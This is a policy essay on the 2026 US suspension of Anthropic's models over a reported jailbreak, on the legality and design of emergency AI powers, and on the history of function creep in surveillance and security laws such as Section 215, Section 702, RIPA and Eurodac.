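Publicity means people can find out which rules bind them. The June 12 order failed this test, since the public learned of it from Anthropic. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. But the letter gave no facts to support this and did not mention the jailbreak.

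The White House has less excuse for withholding the framework, because it had two months to write it and no emergency prevents its release. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House has a reasonable case for keeping the hacking benchmark secret, since a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who reviews a model and how a company can object.

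On September 9, more than 25 groups from left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed the framework for selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Even insiders were unsure what it covered. One source paraphrased its definition of a frontier model to Axios as "you know what I mean".

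Prospectivity means that people can know a rule before they act. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch. Frazier concedes that a few scholars had predicted that export law might one day cover AI models, but developers had not been planning for it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A developer who heard this would know that the power exists, but not which flaw would trigger it.

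Legality, the hardest of the four to judge, means that officials act only where they have clear authority. Export law covers technology sent abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers.

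The government's own record makes its position harder to defend. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. This suggests that Commerce lacked the power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has. The order's scope is also a problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined list of countries. His ban also applied to people outside that group, such as a Canadian student.

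The government does have some arguments. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called its legal framework "facially plausible". The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick restricted whole models and never identified any such output. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival copies some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the first model's answers. On this view, giving access to a model comes close to giving away the technology. But the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

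The critics have the stronger argument, at least on ordinary remote use, but no court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was dismissed after the government restored access.

The GPT-5.6 request raises a different question of legality, because officials don't need a statute to ask a company for a favour. The Center for American Progress argues that the Anthropic order was an "implicit threat" to every other developer, which effectively made the later request an order. That probably explains part of OpenAI's cooperation, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the company was already working with officials on the release before the Anthropic shutdown.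 Leicht says developers comply partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them.

The fourth principle, generality, requires officials to treat like cases alike. Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every one could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If that ability was the danger, it made little sense to restrict only Anthropic. The cases were not quite alike, though, because Fable has much stronger hacking abilities behind its safeguards than those models do. An official could reasonably treat a small bypass as a sign that a larger one was possible.

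The GPT-5.6 restrictions weaken the complaint that the government had singled out one company, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. The August framework draws a new distinction by leaving out open models. That exemption should reassure Sacks, who feared that rules for closed models would shut off open ones. But if danger is the reason for review, it's odd to exempt open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

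### The government's case

The risk was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown doubts the legal theory but accepts that the finding of risk from foreign military intelligence "has a factual basis in public record". Fable used the same underlying model and was already public, so the government could not wait months for an ordinary rule with public comment. The Commerce Department regularly stops sales of chip technology to China with letters that take effect immediately. Kessler said that, unlike export licences, such letters don't need sign-off from other departments. He denied that a complaint from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, saying "It wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment.

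Officials also say they tried a milder measure first. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein relays, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter.

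No existing statute fitted the problem well. The Harvard essay finds the alternatives no better. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and an emergency power over foreign technology deals with imports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off directives.

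These arguments largely excuse the first few days. They are less persuasive about what followed, since urgency doesn't explain why officials published no evidence once the models were offline. The administration had also helped create the legal gap by rescinding, in May 2025, a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the export control list. And the lack of a suitable statute doesn't give the president power to act without one, as the Supreme Court ruled when Truman seized the steel mills.

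Even if Lutnick had the authority, parts of the order were broader than its aim required. The clearest example is the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned on June 15 that it might lock out some of the researchers who could fix the problem. Lutnick exempted the foreign employees from the Mythos restrictions eleven days later, and he probably could have done so in the first letter.

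The order's worldwide reach is harder to judge. A ban limited to Russia, China and similar countries would have matched the regulation he cited, but it might not have stopped the people he was worried about, because users can disguise their location with cheap software. The eventual remedy was much narrower. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The filter took some time to build, so a short suspension could have been defensible in the meantime.

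### The same complaint from opposite sides

The Cato Institute usually wants less regulation and the Center for American Progress (CAP) usually wants more, but they describe this episode in similar terms. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for Cato, Londoño (2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise", while CAP called it "de facto licensing". Both objected to the secrecy and feared that a president could use the power against political opponents. CAP imagined an administration that secretly gave the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denied it to the Democrats. CAP's example is a hypothetical about what the arrangement permits, and it offers no evidence that anyone has tried this.

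Londoño dislikes the idea of an "FDA for AI", which would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He argues that such bodies invite regulatory capture and political favouritism. Yet he thinks the ad hoc system might be worse, because a regulator set up by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons, allow appeals and stay within limits written into law. In August the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) also asked whether, under the hidden framework, a laboratory is liable for the damage if it makes a false safety claim and the government still clears its model.

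Both organizations want Congress to act, but they disagree about how much power it should grant. Londoño wants a statute that confines officials to significant, clearly defined risks, leaves innovation to industry and does not require routine approval before release. CAP wants more demanding rules for frontier developers, and says Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. Safeguards on that power would include mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. CAP also concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate".

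The disagreement is mainly about whether limits written into a statute would restrain a president. If they would, CAP's proposal is better suited to a real emergency, because officials could act quickly without stretching export law. But if a determined president could get around them, Congress would have provided a stronger legal basis for the same abuse. The events of June offer some support for CAP, since the lack of a statutory power did not stop the administration from acting. Cato can answer that the legal doubts gave the administration's opponents grounds to sue, and that an explicit power would remove some of those grounds.

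### What a lawful emergency power would contain

Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If Congress created such a process through, say, a Model Suspension Act, the law would need at least four safeguards to improve on what happened in June.

The Act would first need published criteria for suspending a model. It might allow suspension only if the model gives attackers a serious ability they can't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much work an attack still requires and how easily others could discover the technique. On the company's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because older models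 could do the same thing. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes its own flaws look small, so an independent body should set and apply the scale. Amodei himself has proposed that the power to block a model should depend on third-party assessment.

Suspensions would also need a time limit. An emergency restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. If the same limit had applied to Lutnick's order, he would have had to justify it by June 26 or let it lapse. A suspension could expire before a dangerous flaw is fixed, so the Act should let a judge extend it based on evidence.

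Reviews before release need a deadline too. Leicht expects officials to learn that they can delay a model without forbidding it, by dragging out the tests and returning calls "on Monday instead of Friday". The Act could prevent this by letting a developer release the model after 30 days unless officials have issued a formal suspension.

Judicial review would have to work faster than it did in June, and cover more. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the general law on court review of federal agencies, so challengers have fewer arguments available. A short order can also end before a court rules on it, as happened when the government lifted the controls on Legion a week after the company sued. The Act could let a court rule on an order that has already ended and hear classified evidence in private. Although judges are poorly placed to decide how dangerous a piece of attack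 code is, they can ask whether the agency tested the model, compared it with others on the market and considered a narrower fix.

Disclosure would let people outside the courtroom check the decision too. The agency could publish each order with its reasons and hold back the technical details until the developer has fixed the flaw. The duty to disclose should also cover informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. Otherwise officials would seldom use the Act, because a phone call could get the same result with no criteria, deadline or judge. CAP similarly asks for safeguards "regardless of the authority used".

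Leicht sees most of the government's moves as panicky improvisation rather than malice, and is more concerned about who holds the power. The June order puts the NSA at the centre of the system and classifies its threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the threshold is a good one. He would divide authority among intelligence agencies, civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. This would make abuse harder, but officials who needed to act within hours would have more people to consult.

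An emergency power should restrict models without regard to their users' nationality. A company can obey a nationality ban only by shutting everyone out, as Anthropic did, or by checking every user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's analysis, advised businesses to consider identifying which of their users were foreign nationals with access to the two models. Lutnick's order collected no information about anyone, but a longer ban on the same terms would have pushed companies towards identity checks. He also made it a condition that Anthropic report malicious activity, and those reports could identify customers. The Act should define malicious activity and specify when a report may include a customer's name and how agencies may use it.

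## Function creep: security powers that outgrew their stated aims

Reports that Anthropic sends the government about malicious users might still be in official files years after people stop worrying about Fable 5. People who distrust AI safety rules often point to the history of such files and the powers behind them. They argue that officials say a power is for catching terrorists, then later use it on drug dealers, protesters and parents. Much of that history is true, but the wider use was sometimes allowed by the original statute, sometimes approved in a public vote, and sometimes illegal.

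### What counts as creep

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept. He defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper role of a data-processing system.

Suppose a city installs cameras that read number plates to charge drivers for parking. Adding cameras at a second car park changes nothing important. Then the police ask to look for stolen cars, and a year later for the cars of suspected burglars. Eventually they use the records to find out who attended a political meeting. Each request resembled the one before, but the city now has a different kind of system that nobody decided to build. This is what Koops means by an imperceptible and transformative change. "Contestable" means that people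 can fairly demand the debate they missed. The new use may still be a good one, as catching burglars may be.

A power to search people in the street can drift in the same way, although it is not a data-processing system. Two other things are often called function creep. In **openly legislated expansion**, a parliament debates a wider power and votes for it. Even if the new power is a bad one, voters can see who approved it and object. In **plain abuse**, someone breaks a rule that everyone already accepts, as when a police officer looks up a former partner's address, and the remedy is to enforce the rule.

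In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that creep is normal for algorithmic systems, because engineers build them to be repurposed. On this view, talk of creep wrongly suggests that someone once had the system under control. Kornweitz adds that whoever has the most influence usually decides what counts as the original purpose. The argument is persuasive for general-purpose software but less so for legal powers, since a statute can state a purpose and a court can enforce it. The warning is still useful, because the narrow purpose of several security laws appeared only in politicians' speeches.

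Powers and databases can expand by at least six routes:

- **New purposes:** officials apply the power to a different kind of problem.
- **New users:** another agency gets access to the data.
- **New targets:** the power reaches people it did not cover before.
- **Lower thresholds:** officials need less evidence, or less senior approval.
- **Permanence:** a temporary power keeps being renewed.
- **Secret reinterpretation:** officials or a closed court read the same text more widely and tell nobody.

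### Phone records under Section 215

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks to help investigators find terrorists. Section 215 expanded the FBI's power to demand business records. An older law had limited that power to a few kinds of company, such as hotels and car rental firms, and required specific facts suggesting that the person whose records it sought was a foreign agent. Section 215 removed both limits and let the FBI seek "any tangible things" for a terrorism or espionage investigation. The FBI had to apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government. From 2006 it also had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation.

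In May 2006 the court interpreted that text in a way few readers would have guessed. It accepted that practically all of a phone company's call records were relevant to terrorism investigations, because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them. The NSA had been collecting such records since 2001 on the president's authority alone. Now companies had to send it the numbers, time and length of their customers' calls every day, though not what anyone said. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, when hardly any voters could have known how it was being used. They found out in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

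The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined the collection in a January 2014 report. Analysts could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but could then follow its contacts for three steps. If each phone has 75 new contacts, the first step reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third more than 420,000. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome.

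The NSA also abused its power, or was at least careless with it. In 2009 it told the court that it had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. The court had relied on that standard when it approved the collection.

A federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) that Section 215 had never authorized the programme, because records don't become relevant to an investigation just because they might be useful one day. Congress banned the bulk collection a month later and left the records with the phone companies, which had to search them on request. The NSA still received 534 million call records under this narrower scheme in 2017, counting duplicates, from orders on 40 targets. In 2018 the agency deleted three years of records because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive.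 It then shut the scheme down, and Section 215 expired in March 2020.

### Delayed-notice searches

Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act covers what police call "sneak and peek" searches. Officers with a warrant enter a home or office while nobody is there, look around, take photographs and leave. They tell the owner weeks later. Congress adopted the section as part of its response to the attacks, and it is clearly useful to an investigator watching a terrorist cell.

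The text, however, covers evidence of any federal crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) lists the conditions. A judge must find that immediate notice might have a bad result, such as a suspect fleeing or someone destroying evidence. Officers generally can't take anything, and they must tell the owner within 30 days unless a judge extends the period.

Few delayed-notice searches have concerned terrorism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation counted only 51 terrorism requests among 11,129 in fiscal 2013, or about 0.5 percent (Common Dreams, 2014). In fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, courts issued nearly 20,000 of these warrants. More than 70 percent were for drug cases, and officers used them in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations. In U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*, drug offences still make up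 72 percent of warrants, with fraud at 6 percent and weapons offences at 5 percent. Judges refused 73 of the 16,987 requests that year.

EFF's Mark Jaycox argued that these figures confirmed what privacy advocates had feared in 2001, since police were using an exceptional tool every day. He was right about the daily use, but it is doubtful that the power had outgrown its original scope. Federal appeals courts already disagreed about covert searches before the PATRIOT Act, and two of the leading cases involved suspected methamphetamine laboratories. Section 213 settled that disagreement in a statute that its sponsors had presented as a response to terrorism. Critics can fairly complain that the public heard about terrorism when the text also allowed covert searches in drug cases, but anyone who read the section in October 2001 could have seen that it did.

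Congress has corrected very little. In 2006 it stopped allowing delay on the grounds that notice might hold up a trial, and it set a 90-day guideline for extensions. It also ordered annual public reports, which are the main reason the figures are known. It did not restrict the searches to terrorism or serious crimes, and it never gave the section an expiry date.

### The FBI and Section 702

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to let the government spy on foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies. The government did not need a separate court order for each target. It could not target Americans, but if a target in Karachi wrote to someone in Ohio, the message went into a government database. The FBI received the data on a small share of targets, about 3 percent in 2025, and could search it for an American's name, phone number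 or email address without a warrant.

ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, explains that until 2024 the FBI could use these searches to look for evidence of ordinary crimes as well as for foreign intelligence. The surveillance court had approved the procedures. Congress had justified the collection on the grounds that its targets were foreign, but under these procedures it also became a resource for domestic policing.

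Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023) put the FBI's 2021 total at 3.4 million searches for Americans, a figure later revised to 2.97 million. The FBI ran about 1.9 million of the search terms in a few large batches to look for potential victims of foreign hackers. Potential victims may welcome such a search, so the total is a poor measure of harm.

A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021, Common Dreams reported. The people it searched for included crime victims and protesters arrested after the police killing of George Floyd. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also lists searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and 1,600 Americans who had flown through a particular airport. The oversight board found that improper searches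 connected with civil unrest alone "numbered in the tens of thousands" in just over a year, as quoted by the privacy group EPIC (2023).

FBI rules already forbade these searches, so they were abuse rather than function creep. According to PBS, a presidential advisory board blamed them on "complacency, a lack of proper procedures, and the sheer volume" of activity. That sounds more like negligence than a plan to spy on protesters. But an agent could search for thousands of donors so casually only because the data was already in the system and searching it for Americans was routine.

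The FBI first tried to correct itself by changing its software and training, and the total fell to 119,383 in 2022. But the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, estimated in its *FISA Section 702 Issue Brief* (2023) that about 8,000 searches that year still broke the rules. In April 2024 Congress banned searches that look only for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must preserve or disclose in litigation. The FBI then reported 5,518 searches for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025.

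ODNI attributes most of this drop to technical controls and to agents' caution about the new rules. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* counted 56 changes in the 2024 law and found that supporters and critics disagreed on how to interpret the numbers. By April 2026, the oversight board had only one of its five members left. That member warned that failing to search for Americans where appropriate could leave threats undetected, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

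The law that narrowed the FBI's searches also widened the programme by adding the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths to the definition of foreign intelligence. Congress made this change openly, by voting on a published text, and the surveillance court approved collection for that purpose in April 2025. The estimated number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025.

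The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a sunset clause repealed Section 702 on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to renew it. Existing court orders stay in force until they run out, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. Before the repeal, two Republican committee chairs had urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

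Major intelligence powers seldom end through a sunset clause, and this one lapsed in unusual circumstances. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The lapse was therefore partly about who would hold the power. By November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who has opposed the law for years, was holding out for major reforms. Privacy advocates have long wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans.

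### British councils and the Poole school case

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) was meant to put covert surveillance by public bodies on a legal footing that respected human rights. It let a senior council officer authorize colleagues to watch someone secretly if this was proportionate and was necessary on one of several grounds, including "preventing or detecting crime". At first the Act did not require a judge's approval or set a minimum seriousness for the crime. British newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law, though it was always broader, and were shocked to find councils using it against people who let their dogs foul the pavement. The campaign group Big Brother Watch asked councils for their records and in 2010 reported 8,575 operations over two years.

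One of the operations followed two calls to Poole Borough Council, on the south coast of England, in early 2008. The callers said Jenny Paton had given a false address to get her youngest child into an oversubscribed primary school. She and her partner owned two houses, one outside the catchment area, and the documents she sent did not show clearly where the family lived. The council's head of children's services applied to have the family watched, and the head of legal services agreed the same day.

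The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Paton v Poole Borough Council* (2010) gives a full account of what followed. For three weeks an education officer drove past both houses daily. He once followed Paton and her children along ten named roads to a school. The application form listed "In the interests of national security" among the grounds for the operation. It also stated as fact that Paton's documents were fraudulent, although the officer was supposed to find out whether they were. The relevant date for her address, January 11, had passed a month before he began. He concluded that the family lived at the wrong house, but the council decided they had probably lived at the right one on January 11 and gave the child the place.

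The tribunal ruled that the surveillance was unlawful and found that the council's real purpose was to enforce its admissions policy, not to detect crime. The council had never prosecuted a parent for giving a false address, or threatened to, and the application form did not warn that doing so might be a crime. Nobody had considered why three children aged between three and ten, who were not suspected of anything, needed watching. The tribunal did accept that the suspicions had a factual basis, that false addresses were a real problem for schools, and that nobody was building a secret database.

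Poole is weak evidence that RIPA's text let councils do whatever they liked, because the tribunal held that the statute did not allow this operation. But the council had used the power for catchment checks two other times, according to The Independent's *Council defends 'minimal' spying*, and it needed approval only from its own staff. Paton found out because the council told her, but most people a council watches never learn of it and so can't complain.

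Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* reported that the council apologized and gave up using RIPA for school places. In 2012, Parliament required councils in England and Wales to get a magistrate's approval for this kind of surveillance. It also limited its use to crimes that carry at least six months in prison and a few others, such as selling alcohol to children. Paton's supposed offence might have passed that test, since fraud carries a long maximum sentence, but a magistrate would probably have asked why the form named no crime.

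### Stop and search under Section 44

Section 44 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 let the police search people without suspecting them of anything. A senior officer first had to authorize searches in a particular area as "expedient" for preventing terrorism. The authorization could last up to 28 days, and a minister had to confirm it. Any uniformed officer could then stop anyone in the area and search for articles connected with terrorism. The section was clearly written for temporary alerts, but it did not forbid the police to cover a whole city or to renew the authorization as soon as it expired.

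The Metropolitan Police kept Greater London under continuous authorization from February 2001, and the public learned of this only because two people sued. In September 2003, officers stopped Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to protest outside an arms fair in east London, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had come to film the protest. The officers found nothing related to terrorism on either of them.

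British courts upheld the searches, and the House of Lords confirmed in 2006 that "expedient" does not mean "necessary". But in *Gillan and Quinton v. United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the power violated the right to private life, because an officer could act on a hunch alone and the law had no adequate safeguards against abuse. According to the judgment, searches had risen from 33,177 in 2004–05 to 117,278 in 2007–08. Home Office figures for 2009–10 show 101,248 searches and 506 arrests, none for terrorism.

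A lack of terrorism arrests doesn't prove that the searches were useless, since visible searches might deter an attacker, but the government never produced much evidence of deterrence. Its own independent reviewer of terrorism law, Lord Carlile, thought the police were overusing the power. He complained that officers were trying to balance their racial statistics by searching people who plainly fitted no terrorist profile.

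The home secretary suspended searches of individuals without suspicion in July 2010, and Parliament later replaced the section. To authorize such searches, a senior officer must now reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place and consider the searches necessary. An authorization lasts at most 14 days and can't cover a larger area than the threat requires. The police in Great Britain first used the new power in September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a London Underground train. Such a large drop in use suggests that a higher threshold can reverse the growth of a power, at least when a court has forced the change.

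### Eurodac

The European Union set up Eurodac, a fingerprint database, to decide which country should handle an asylum claim. If someone who had applied in Italy later applied in Germany, a match would reveal the earlier application. The founding regulation, from 2000, allowed no other use. It covered people aged fourteen or over who sought asylum or were caught crossing the EU's outer border irregularly, and gave the police no access for criminal investigations.

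In 2013 the EU opened the database to police forces and to Europol, its police agency, for investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU watchdog, had objected that authorities should not use data for a new purpose just because it had already been collected. It also saw no good evidence that the police needed these fingerprints in particular. The legislators partly answered the objection by requiring officers to search other fingerprint databases first and to have reasonable grounds to think a match will help in a specific case.

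A second regulation, from 2024, changed Eurodac much more. From June 2026 the system applies to children as young as six. It now also holds facial images, names and copies of identity documents. Its stated purposes include controlling irregular migration and helping to return people to their home countries. The storage period for data on people caught at the border was two years in 2000 and eighteen months after 2013, and is now five years.

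No court has reversed Eurodac's expansion. Lawmakers approved every step in a public vote, so Eurodac fits only part of Koops's definition. Comparing the 2000 and 2024 texts shows the transformation, though each stage had its own arguments and majority. The people in the database cannot vote in European elections. The case also shows the limits of purpose limitation. Kornweitz points out that it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, but the EU did not need to settle that question because it could write the new purposes into the law.

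### TraceTogether

Singapore introduced TraceTogether as a phone app in March 2020 and later added a small token. Devices near each other exchanged codes by Bluetooth so that health officials could find people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, assured the public that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. By the start of 2021 nearly 80 percent of residents were taking part.

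No statute backed that assurance, and Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already let the police demand any data they needed for a criminal investigation. On January 4, 2021, a junior minister confirmed in parliament that this included TraceTogether data. Balakrishnan admitted the next day that he had not been thinking of the Code when he gave his assurance. The police had obtained TraceTogether data once, in a murder case, and apparently got nothing useful from it.

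A month later, in February, parliament passed a law that limited the use of contact-tracing data to contact tracing, except in investigations of seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, rape and terrorism. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. Critics noted that the law legalized part of what the minister had promised would not happen, though its exception was much narrower than the Code, which applied to any offence. The government ended the programme after the pandemic and said it had deleted the identifiable data, apart from what it had to keep for the murder case.

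If Balakrishnan's account is true, and nobody has shown otherwise, this was function creep, but the stated purpose was not a pretext. The designers had also limited the data that could be misused. The app recorded which devices had been near each other, not where they were, and deleted the records after 25 days unless a health official needed them.

### France's Olympic video analysis

A French law of May 2023 let the authorities test software that watches live camera footage and alerts an operator to eight kinds of incident, such as a fire, an abandoned object or a sudden crowd movement. Ministers presented the law as protection for the 2024 Paris Olympics, but it covered any large sporting, recreational or cultural event that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious danger to the public. It authorized the trial until March 31, 2025, more than six months after the Games. The law forbade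 facial recognition and any use of biometric data.

An official evaluation committee reported in early 2025 that the software detected people in areas closed to the public fairly well but detected abandoned objects poorly. Of 270 alerts about such objects on the national railway, only 21 were relevant. The prime minister's office had said in October 2024, before the committee finished, that it favoured wider use.

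In March 2025 parliament voted to extend the trial to 2027 as part of a law on public transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April because it had too little connection with the original bill, and did not decide whether the software violated anyone's rights. The government then included an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, where the connection is easier to defend.

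The extension would have made a temporary power last longer, but it would also have kept an important limit on its function, the ban on facial recognition. A critic who predicts that France will eventually lift that ban may prove right, but the trial is evidence only about the power's duration.

### Which expansions the text already allowed

The cases used different routes, and some used more than one.

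| Case | Main route | Did the original text allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 215 phone records | Secret reinterpretation | A secret court said yes; an appeals court said no |
| Delayed-notice searches | New purposes, compared with the public justification | Yes, for any federal crime |
| Section 702: searches for evidence of crime | New purposes | Yes, under court-approved procedures, until 2024 |
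| Section 702: searches for donors and protesters | Plain abuse | No |
| Section 702: drug trafficking | New purposes, by open vote | No; Congress changed the definition |
| Surveillance of the Paton family | New purposes and new targets | No, according to the tribunal |
| Section 44 searches | Permanence and new targets | Yes, according to the House of Lords |
| Eurodac | New users, new purposes and new targets, by open vote | No; the EU passed new regulations |
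| TraceTogether | New users | Yes, under the general criminal procedure law |
| French video analysis | Permanence, by open vote | No; an extension needs a new law |

No case in the table is mainly about a lower threshold. The clearest example came in 2001, when Section 215 itself replaced the requirement for specific facts about a suspect with a much weaker test. Congress made this change openly, and the secret reinterpretation would have been much harder without it.

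Where the original text allowed the wider use, a careful reader could have found it from the start, though for TraceTogether they would have had to look in a different statute. "Creep" is slightly misleading for these cases because officials were making fuller use of a law that had not changed. Tighter drafting, such as limiting delayed-notice searches to terrorism, could have prevented most of the wider use.

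Where the text did not allow the wider use, its limits had different effects. In Eurodac and the French trial, politicians had to return to the legislature and defend the change in public, which slowed the French extension but hardly slowed Eurodac. The limits in RIPA and on the FBI's searches did not stop officials, because nobody outside the organization checked a search before it happened. Even a good lawyer could not have told the public what Section 215 meant, because the ruling that interpreted it was secret.

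## Whether past expansion predicts future expansion

Critics of AI safety rules use histories like these to argue that because security powers have often expanded, a similar power created by a new AI rule will probably expand too. This is a reasonable way to argue, but "often" can mean either many times or in a large share of cases. Security powers have certainly expanded many times. The forecast is justified only if a large share of them expanded, and a list of expansions can't establish that because it leaves out the powers that didn't expand.

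### Why a list of scandals gives no rate

People usually hear about a security power when it causes a scandal. If a council secretly follows a family to school, the case ends up before a tribunal and in the newspapers, but journalists have no story when a council uses the same power twice a year to catch people dumping rubbish. Because of this selection bias, any list of famous powers will contain many that grew, whatever the true rate of expansion.

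An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a country created 100 security powers over thirty years, and reporters, courts and watchdogs have documented ten that expanded. Perhaps those ten are the only ones that did, and investigators found them all. The rate of expansion is then 10 percent. Or perhaps 80 powers expanded, mostly in secret or in ways nobody noticed, and investigators found one in eight. The rate is then 80 percent. The relationship is:

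known expansions = powers created × share that expanded × share of expansions that came to light

The first possibility gives 100 × 0.10 × 1 = 10, and the second gives 100 × 0.80 × 0.125 = 10. The ten case histories therefore can't show which possibility is true, and an eleventh scandal would hardly help. Researchers could better distinguish the two by picking 20 of the 100 powers at random and tracing how officials had used each one. They would expect to find about two expansions in the first case and about sixteen in the second.

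The selection problem doesn't favour defenders of new powers, because the known cases of expansion could be a small part of the total. The secret court's broad reading of Section 215 stayed hidden for seven years, and similar readings may still be hidden. Researchers would also have to agree on what to count as expansion. Delayed-notice searches, for example, went beyond what politicians described in 2001 but not beyond what the law allowed.

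No study appears to have drawn such a sample for security powers. The closest study covers temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reported that temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all new laws in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. He also reported that most of them had expired, contrary to the common belief that temporary laws seldom do.

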